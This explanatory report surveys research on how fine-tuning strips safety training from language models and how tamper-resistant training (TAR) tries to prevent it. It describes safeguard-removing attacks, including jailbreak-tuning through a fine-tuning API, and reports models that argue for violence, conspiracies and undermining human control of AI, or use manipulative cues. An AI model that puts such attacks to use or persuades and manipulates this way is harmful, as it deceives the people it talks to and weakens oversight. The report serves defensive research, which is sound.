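# Can safety training be protected from removal by fine-tuning? Tamper-resistant training, safety-data mixing, screening of fine-tuning jobs, and the case of manipulative persuasion

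## Why can fine-tuning remove safety training?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine how probable each next token is, and developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. It learns grammar, facts and programming this way, along with whatever the text contained about poisons, fraud and malware. A pretrained model only continues text and has no settled habit of refusing anything, so developers train it again on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better (the best-known version of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Safety training is the part of this second stage that makes the model decline harmful requests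 or avoid harmful behaviour.

Fine-tuning is a further round of training on the finished model, usually with a much smaller dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, a school on its lesson plans. For a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and desired replies $y$, the procedure looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

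where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the desired reply, given the prompt and the reply so far. The expression contains no term for refusals. If the weights that best fit the new examples also happen to be weights under which the model stops refusing, nothing in the procedure steers away from them.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. This is expensive for large models, so many people use a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which has also made tampering with a large model cheap. The method, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices in each layer. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA at rank 32 trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape but which together hold one sixty-fourth as many numbers. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter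 model, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by up to 10,000 times and matched the quality of full fine-tuning on the paper's tests.

### Who holds the weights

A developer's options for protecting safety training depend on whether it has published the model's weights. Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download these open-weight models, change them on their own hardware and run them without telling anybody. Other companies keep the weights and sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains a private copy of the model that the customer can use without seeing its weights.

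*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds: removing dangerous knowledge from the model, training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and cutting off users who misbehave. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't enforce the last two on copies running on other people's computers, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. An API provider is in a far better position because it still decides which data to accept, how to train on them and who may use the resulting model, and it can check each job at all of these points.

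### The discovery of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tried both situations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's API and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on its published weights. Then they gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' own policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. Their main figure was the share of requests that drew the worst grade. Later papers mostly report a close relative of it, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. (They use the name even when no attacker is involved.)

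Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred. Developers had used thousands or even millions of data points for the safety training that these few examples undid.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the models' safety training. After one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Safety weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and deception, and political campaigning than for other categories, on both models and with every harmless dataset tried. Qi and colleagues speculated that the original safety data may have covered those categories thinly.

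Both models are long out of date, and the researchers disclosed their results to OpenAI before publication. These numbers therefore don't apply to any service sold today, though the effect persists.

### Why so little training is enough

One explanation is that safety training changes less than it appears to. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock refusals. They then took the pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, and made it begin each reply with an apology and a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, a Google model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1%. Models already learn in pretraining that a text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give harmful content. Safety training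 can therefore make a model look safe by changing little beyond the start of its replies.

The same paper checked whether real safety training takes this shortcut. It compared the safety-trained and the pretrained model token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The two models differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that. A little algebra shows why this passes ordinary tests. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

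$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training that drives the first factor to zero also drives the product to zero, even if the second factor, the probability of continuing once the answer has begun, stays at one. The usual training methods do little to lower the second factor. People who write example answers do not write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized for it.

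Fine-tuning on harmful examples makes its largest corrections at the opening tokens, where the protection is thin, because the safety-trained model assigns those tokens the lowest probability. In the paper's test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Qi and colleagues tried two ways to address this shallowness. First, they trained the model on answers that start out harmful and then turn back to a refusal. This made the model much harder to attack by supplying the start of an answer, and it lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still made it unsafe. Second, they changed the fine-tuning procedure to limit how far the first five tokens of an answer could move from the original model's behaviour. After training on a hundred harmful examples,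 the attack success rate was 4.6%, against 88.9% with the ordinary procedure, and the model learned harmless tasks nearly as well as before. This is a strong result for a fine-tuning API, where the provider chooses the procedure, but it doesn't protect open-weight models, because an attacker can use the ordinary procedure.

Later work has extended the protection further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on safety data in a staged order and measured about three times as much total suppression of unsafe tokens as with the standard method. The gain lasted well past the opening of the reply. The paper credits this depth for the models' better resistance to attacks that supply the first words of an answer. Such attacks do not change the model's weights, so the result is little evidence of resistance to fine-tuning.

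Evidence from inside the network also suggests that safety training is shallow. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, a study with synthetic data, found that three common methods of safety training change the weights only minimally. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, examined a Llama model that had lost its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. The internal signal for refusal still rose through the layers when the model read a harmful request, but a competing signal for compliance now rose earlier and higher, and overrode it. When the researchers copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, at the point where the reply begins, they restored 96.9% of refusal's original margin over compliance.

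Safety training was as easy to restore as it was to remove. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on five thousand. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar view through a different analysis, describing safety behaviours as "not erased but shifted" within the weights. This is encouraging for anyone trying to restore a model's safety, but less reassuring about attackers, because the harmful abilities were also in the model all along.

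### Does harmless data always do harm?

The newest measurements of harmless fine-tuning come from the same paper by Guo and colleagues. They used two newer open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and samples from Alpaca. These are the attack success rates:

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
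| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the collapse. A Llama model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples initially complied with 0% of harmful requests, but this rose to 59.6% after full fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples. The ordinary Llama model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests when Guo and colleagues chose the hundred examples whose training signal ran least against safety. The collapse therefore did not depend on the few outlying examples that earlier researchers had blamed.

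These numbers need some care, because training that badly damages a model's general knowledge will damage other things as well. The paper reports only a mild loss of general ability, but its own table makes that hard to accept for full fine-tuning. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55% after a hundred examples and to 28% after five thousand. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%.

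Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They argue that the loss of safety is often due to poor training choices rather than an inherent conflict between safety and usefulness. With better-chosen settings, they cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5%. By contrast, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains a new skill. These limits depend partly on how similar the safety data is to the data for the new skill.

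The LoRA rows suggest that both sides are partly right. LoRA fine-tuning on a hundred examples left refusals intact, so harmless data does not always remove safety training. After five thousand examples, Llama complied with 44.8% of harmful requests but still scored 65.3% on MMLU, a loss too small for crude damage to explain the compliance. Qwen barely changed under the same training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of attacks under uniform conditions and also found that harmless samples can weaken safety, though the success of attacks in general varied considerably between models.

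Researchers have not agreed on why fine-tuning can remove safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists four possible explanations: protection confined to the first tokens, protection confined to a sparse set of weights, an "elasticity" that pulls a model back towards its far larger pretraining, and similarity between the customer's data and the safety data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety training as ordinary forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones, and found that the loss was worse when harmful samples were mixed in. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Guo and colleagues tested only mid-sized models, and it is an open question whether the largest current systems behave the same way.

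### The safety gap

An attack success rate shows that a model complies, but not that its answers are useful. A model that agrees to explain how to culture a pathogen and then writes nonsense has lost its restraint without helping the user. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that earlier scoring methods overstated the success of attacks for this reason, and that attacks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. Their StrongREJECT score rates, from 0 to 1, how specific and useful a reply's help is with a forbidden request.

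The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests models for hazardous knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are closely related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse to answer them. This lets testers measure a model's hazardous knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

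Dombrowski and colleagues combine willingness and knowledge in a measure called the safety gap, which is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. Ideally, this capability would be measured by correct answers to real weapons questions, but no such test is public, and publishing one would be risky. They instead multiply the model's accuracy on WMDP by its rate of compliance with a new set of openly dangerous requests, as judged by the StrongREJECT evaluator. For example, a model that answers 85% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5% of the requests would score about 0.04. At 95% compliance, the same model would score about 0.81.

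Dombrowski and colleagues measured Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters before and after removing the safeguards, mostly by fine-tuning. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests in most cases, though the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often. The stripped models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. A large model with safeguards therefore looks about as safe as a small one, but is a good deal more dangerous than the small one once both are stripped. A developer who tests only the finished, refusing model will miss this widening gap, and in 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested anything else.

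The product is a rough measure because it assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as well as it answers related harmless ones, which may overstate the attacker's success. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' answers to plain trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. Another technique, which edits the weights without training, lowered it very little. The study covered two model families, neither built to resist tampering.

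### What would count as a defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that a model would have to meet to be immune to such attacks. It defines the attacker's budget as enough data and computing power for some number of training steps, but too little to build a model from scratch. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and a threshold that the model's score must not cross.

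The first condition is resistance, which can be strong or weak. Under strong resistance, the model stays below the threshold however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, the model eventually crosses it, and the defender aims to make that take more training steps than the attacker can run. It matters a great deal which kind a paper claims. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for instance, says that its method slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

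Stability means that the protected model remains about as good at harmless tasks as the original, which researchers usually check with MMLU and similar tests. It should also be no easier to trick with clever prompts. Generalisation means that the protection holds against harmful data the defender never saw. At a minimum, this covers new examples of the same kind of harm. A stricter standard includes other kinds, so a defence built using toxic-language data would also have to withstand fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers.

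Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is protected from harmful fine-tuning. They still want it, because without it people with harmless projects would have a strong reason to work out how to undo the defence.

They also ask defenders to attack their own work with full knowledge of how it operates. Average-case safety concerns how a model behaves in ordinary use, including fine-tuning by people who mean no harm. Worst-case security is different because it depends on the best result that any attacker within the budget can get, so one successful method is enough to defeat it. The deepened refusals of Qi and colleagues improved average-case safety but did not provide worst-case security.

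A defence can look secure because its designers tested it only against the attack they expected. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four published defences, mainly for image models, by changing the attacker's data, training method or starting weights one at a time. In many cases the protected model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprotected one.

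## What happens to a model's restraint about persuasion when it is fine-tuned?

Most research on fine-tuning and safety tests whether a model will explain something dangerous or help with a crime. A developer can train a model to refuse every request for a nerve-agent recipe, but wouldn't want it to refuse all persuasion, because talking a nervous parent into a vaccination takes much the same skill as talking a teenager into a violent movement. Restraint about persuasion therefore has to be selective. Fine-tuning could affect a model's ability to persuade, its willingness to try, or the means it uses.

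Ability is how much the model can change people's beliefs or actions when it tries. Willingness is whether it will try for a given goal. Means are the methods it uses, which range from giving accurate reasons to lying, frightening people or making them feel guilty. A model can be willing to persuade but bad at it. It can also pursue a harmful goal using only true statements, or lie for a good one.

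Manipulative persuasion differs from ordinary persuasion in the means it uses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), describes rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaving them free to weigh these. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this account, manipulation harms people even when it fails, because it is an attempt to subvert their judgement. Any further harm depends on whether it works and what the person is led to do.

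### How much persuasive ability is at stake

Today's commercial models are persuasive without special training. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary online workers, 5.9 further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters included four world champions, had picked the topics themselves and had spent about eight paid hours preparing.

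The AI systems' lead seems to come mostly from volume. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems no longer had a lead over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. These limits also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to.

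Claude Opus 4.6 also raised people's donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, though, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. All the listeners were paid volunteers talking to strangers about respectable topics, so these numbers can't be applied to, say, recruitment into terrorism.

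*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, including attempts to make open-weight Llama models more persuasive through further training. Fine-tuning the models on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from an earlier round added only 0.26 points to their persuasive effect, which was not statistically significant. Training a separate model to predict how much a reply would shift the listener, and using it to choose among several candidate replies, added 2.32 points on average. This second method raised a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but it also made the Llama models' claims slightly less accurate.

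The selection method did not change the persuading model's weights, so a safeguard that made those weights hard to change would not have stopped it. Developers' own training can have larger effects. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, and the share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower in the more persuasive version.

An attacker therefore doesn't need fine-tuning to obtain a persuasive model. Any protection against harmful persuasion depends largely on whether the model refuses to argue for the attacker's goal.

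### Counting attempts

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which tests a model's willingness to persuade. It counts persuasion attempts, meaning any content apparently aimed at shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Attempts count whether or not they succeed, because researchers can't ethically test arguments for mass murder on real people, and because an argument that fails to persuade one person may still work on someone more vulnerable.

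In APE, language models play every role. The model under test plays the persuader and is told to convince a user of a stated belief. Another model, usually GPT-4o, plays the user, who initially rejects the belief, with a confidence in it between 0 and 20 out of 100. The conversation normally lasts three rounds. After each of the persuader's messages, an evaluator model reads the conversation and judges whether the latest message tried to persuade the user in the assigned direction. A separate check, adapted from StrongREJECT, identifies open refusals. Each message is classified as an attempt, a refusal, or neither.

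The 600 topics are split evenly into six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, claims that would undermine human control of AI, and acts labelled "non-controversially harmful". The last category covers physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture.

Since the evaluator is a language model, Kowal and colleagues checked its labels against people's. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, leaving out refusals because they are too easy to spot. The evaluator agreed with the majority label 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.66. Agreement on the harmful topics was lower, at 77% with a kappa of 0.55. Kowal and colleagues deliberately included many unusual messages in the sample, so agreement on typical ones may be better.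 Using four other models as evaluators made little difference, with estimates of GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics ranging from 56% to 65%.

The evaluator couldn't grade how strong an attempt was. When GPT-4o rated messages on a 100-point scale of persuasive intensity, its rating matched the intended value only 2% of the time. APE's results therefore count every attempt equally, whether weak or strong.

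GPT-4o's restraint about persuasion was already weak before fine-tuning. When Kowal and colleagues asked it to help with the 100 harmful acts directly, it refused every time. When they told it to persuade someone else to commit the same acts, it tried for 59 of them. Some of the gap may arise because the instruction to persuade was part of the conversation's set-up, while the request for help came from the user. But the result fits Qi and colleagues' suspicion that safety data covers some categories thinly.

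Among other models, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade users on about 30% of the harmful topics, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused. After Kowal and colleagues reported their results to the companies, a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts, and in preliminary tests GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made almost none.

### GPT-4o after fine-tuning

Kowal and colleagues then removed GPT-4o's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, with a form of jailbreak-tuning, an attack that gets harmful training past the provider's checks. These are the percentages of responses on the harmful topics:

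| Topic | Refusals before | Refusals after | Attempts before | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 16 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Human trafficking | 32 | 0 | 67 | 100 |
| Mass murder | 38 | 2 | 48 | 93 |
| Sexual assault of minors | 39 | 0 | 54 | 99 |
| Torture | 9 | 0 | 91 | 100 |

Fine-tuning all but eliminated the refusals. It had rather little to eliminate, however. The unmodified model already argued for torture in 91% of its responses, and across the five topics its average attempt rate rose from about 69% to 98%. (That starting average is higher than the 59 in 100 from the comparison with direct help, and the check with different evaluators gave 64% for the same model. Differences of a few points on APE shouldn't carry much weight.)

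A more demanding experiment would start from a model that hardly ever makes such attempts. Kowal and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, so their results don't show whether those models' stronger restraint would survive. A low starting rate alone is not much reassurance, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards collapsed after fine-tuning on ten examples.

Other fine-tuning studies mostly touch on persuasion in passing. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, used adversarial prompts to test fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on five kinds of harmful request, including "manipulation". The average attack success rate across all five kinds rose from 18.8% to 61.7% after training on one harmful dataset, and to 21.7% after training on legal or cybersecurity data. But "manipulation" here means writing persuasive misinformation or politically sensitive text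 on request. The model doesn't have to answer a listener's objections, so the result is little evidence of how it would behave in a conversation.

### Did the fine-tuned model stay persuasive?

Fine-tuning can produce a model that will argue for anything but argues badly, because the model learns the style and quality of its new examples as well as their compliance. If a weaker model wrote the examples, the fine-tuned model may write like that model. Kowal and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix and say that their version of the attack kept the model's responses about as good and as persuasive as before. They give no measurements there, and refer instead to tests with people in the group's other work.

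A later study with several of the same researchers does provide such measurements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, under instructions that allowed it to lie. In one experiment, 1,092 people talked to a jailbreak-tuned version, and in another, 814 talked to the standard version.

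Among people who heard the case for the conspiracy, belief rose by 13.6 points with the jailbreak-tuned model and by 11.9 points with the standard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups were recruited separately, so the comparison is weaker than a single randomised experiment, but there is no sign that fine-tuning made the model less persuasive. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims from the first, brought belief below its starting level.

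The standard GPT-4o promoted the conspiracy in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the jailbreak-tuned version, so it had practically no restraint on this kind of topic for fine-tuning to remove. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model that Costello and colleagues also tested, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

These experiments support the appendix's claim in the case of conspiracy theories. For violence and trafficking, the only evidence comes from attempts to persuade simulated listeners, and for ethical reasons that will probably remain true.

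### Persuasion without being told to persuade

In APE, someone instructs the model to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) removed that instruction to test whether changing the model could make it start persuading people unprompted. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept APE's topics and simulated user, who still opened by rejecting the claim.

One method they tried was activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Patterns for evil, sycophancy and hallucination gave the model those traits but didn't consistently change how often it tried to persuade. Even a pattern built from APE's own examples of persuasion made little difference.

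Fine-tuning had much larger effects. Chang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on replies in the voice of a stereotypically evil character. They trained another on harmless persuasion, using a public collection of arguments on topics that don't divide people much. The collection included 280 deliberately deceptive arguments, which they took out, leaving about a thousand factual ones. These are the rates of unprompted persuasion attempts in the first round of conversation:

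| Topics | Original model | After evil-persona training | After harmless persuasion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Non-controversially harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The evil-persona result resembles emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. The result for harmless persuasion is more troubling for anyone who fine-tunes models in good faith, because a company that trains a sales assistant or a health coach on honest arguments would have no obvious reason to expect the model to argue for conspiracy theories.

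The 4% on harmful acts is about four topics in a hundred, after a single training run, and could well be chance. The jump from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories is far too large to dismiss as chance.

That jump may have occurred because the fine-tuned model learned to disagree with users. The original model tended to give balanced answers, while the fine-tuned one picked a side and argued for it, often telling the user that it disagreed. In this test the user always begins by rejecting the claim, so a model that has learned to disagree with people will defend the claim, however bad it is. Repeating the test with some users who begin by endorsing the harmful claims would show whether the model had learned to contradict people or to favour harmful positions.

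A tendency to contradict the user doesn't by itself explain the evil-persona model's behavior. When the user denied a harmless fact, the original model argued for the truth 91% of the time, compared with only 6% after evil-persona training.

Both findings come from one small model, and Chang and colleagues did not check the evaluator against human judgement in this modified test. They also counted only arguments in favour of each claim, so the test did not record an attempt when the fine-tuned model argued against a conspiracy theory or a political position. This matters less for the harmful topics, where the concern is advocacy, but it may understate the model's overall tendency to persuade.

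### Manipulative means

Neither APE nor its unprompted version records how a model persuades, so an honest argument and a threat each count as one attempt. These experiments therefore show that fine-tuning can increase persuasion towards harmful ends, but not that it makes a model more manipulative.

The fact-checking in Costello and colleagues' experiments comes closest to measuring a change in the model's methods of persuasion. They used an AI system with web access to rate GPT-4o's claims. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, 26.5% of the jailbreak-tuned version's claims were false, compared with 22.8% for the standard version. The gap was wider when it argued against one, at 11.8% compared with 4.5%, even though a conspiracy theory can usually be debunked with true claims. This suggests that fine-tuning made GPT-4o less truthful in general. The evidence is weak, because the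 comparison is again between separate groups and a false claim may come from carelessness rather than an attempt to deceive.

Akbulut and colleagues directly measured a model's use of manipulative techniques, but they changed its instructions and not its weights. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In the policy conversations, they used another language model to detect eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. When they gave Gemini a hidden goal and told it to use such cues, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one. The figure was 8.8% when they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive.

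On policy, both versions of Gemini influenced people more than static information cards did, but the extra manipulation made no significant difference. In finance and health, the version with manipulative instructions had a greater effect on some measures of belief, so these tactics sometimes work. But the amount of manipulation did not reliably predict its success.

If fine-tuning has a similar effect, a model could use manipulative tactics three times as often while making the same number of persuasion attempts and changing the same number of minds. Neither APE nor a study that measured only belief change would detect this, but counting manipulative cues in the model's replies before and after fine-tuning would.

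## How does tamper-resistant training work?

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for changes someone may later make to its weights, as well as for the user prompts that ordinary safety training covers. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how much the safeguard has weakened, and changes the original weights so that the same attack would weaken it less. These methods are alignment-stage defences because the developer builds the protection into the weights before anyone else can train the model.

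The best-known example is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who can change the downloaded weights at will but has limited computing power, for instance enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. Someone who could afford a large fraction of the cost of pretraining could instead train their own model without safeguards. The threat model excludes attacks that rely on prompts. In the terms of Rosati and colleagues, the paper claims weak resistance.

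Tamirisa and colleagues built two versions of tamper-resistant training. One keeps hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security out of a model, and the other makes a model's refusals harder to remove.

### The algorithm

TAR begins with an initial safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call Random Mapping. It trains the model's internal activations on hazardous text to point towards random vectors, one fixed vector for each token, while the model still predicts ordinary text normally. This lowers the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to close to guessing. For refusals, the initial safeguard is the model's existing safety training.

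The tamper-resistance training comes next and has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures the safeguard on the attacked copy, using examples that the simulated attacker did not train on, and calculates a change to the weights that would improve that measurement. The developer then applies the change to the original weights and discards the copy. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this process 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusals.

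The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights that the developer will release, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ for the collection of simulated attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after one of those attacks. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from the collection. The tamper-resistance loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, is low when the safeguard has survived, and the developer computes it on held-out data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$. The two $\lambda$s set how much each half of the objective counts.

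The second half preserves ordinary ability, and it uses the original weights, not the attacked ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ is a set of harmless texts $x$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The last term penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations $h_\theta(x)$ and those of $\theta_{G_0}$, the model after the initial safeguard. Without a term like this, a developer could get perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise.

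Minimising the first half exactly would take far too much computation. The developer needs to know how a small change in $\theta$ would alter the loss after the attack. By the chain rule, this is the slope of the loss at the attacked weights multiplied by the derivative of $\text{attack}(\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$. Each step of the attack follows a slope, so this derivative contains second derivatives of the attacker's loss, for every pair of the model's eight billion weights and for all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues write $\text{attack}(\theta)=\theta+\text{attack}'(\theta)$, where $\text{attack}'(\theta)$ is the displacement that the attack causes, and treat the displacement as a constant. The derivative is then one, so they compute the slope at the attacked weights and apply it unchanged to the original weights. This first-order approximation comes from earlier work on meta-learning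 (training a model so that it will later learn new tasks quickly). TAR uses it for the opposite purpose, to find weights from which the attacker learns slowly.

They also saved computing power by reusing each simulated attack. The weights at step 20 of a 64-step attack are also the result of a 20-step attack, so one run yields attacks of many lengths. They computed the tamper-resistance loss at intervals along the run, for example every fourth step.

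### A worked example with one weight

This invented example uses a model with a single weight $\theta$. The model answers one hazardous question by choosing between two options, and it picks the right one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. After the initial safeguard, $\theta=0$, so $p=0.5$ and the model is guessing.

The attacker fine-tunes on the right answer by minimising $-\log p$, whose slope with respect to the weight is $-(1-p)=-0.5$. One step of size 2 raises the weight from 0 to 1 and the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.73.

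The defender wants the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible, so its tamper-resistance loss is the negative of the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when both options are equally likely. The slope of this loss at the attacked weight is $\theta p(1-p)=1\times0.73\times0.27\approx0.197$. The defender starts from the original weight of 0 and moves against that slope with a step size of 2, which brings the weight to −0.39. If the attacker repeats the attack from there, the weight ends at 0.80 and the probability at 0.69.

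The exact calculation would have multiplied the slope by the derivative of the attack, which is $1-2\times0.5\times0.5=0.5$. The approximate step was therefore in the right direction here but twice the correct size.

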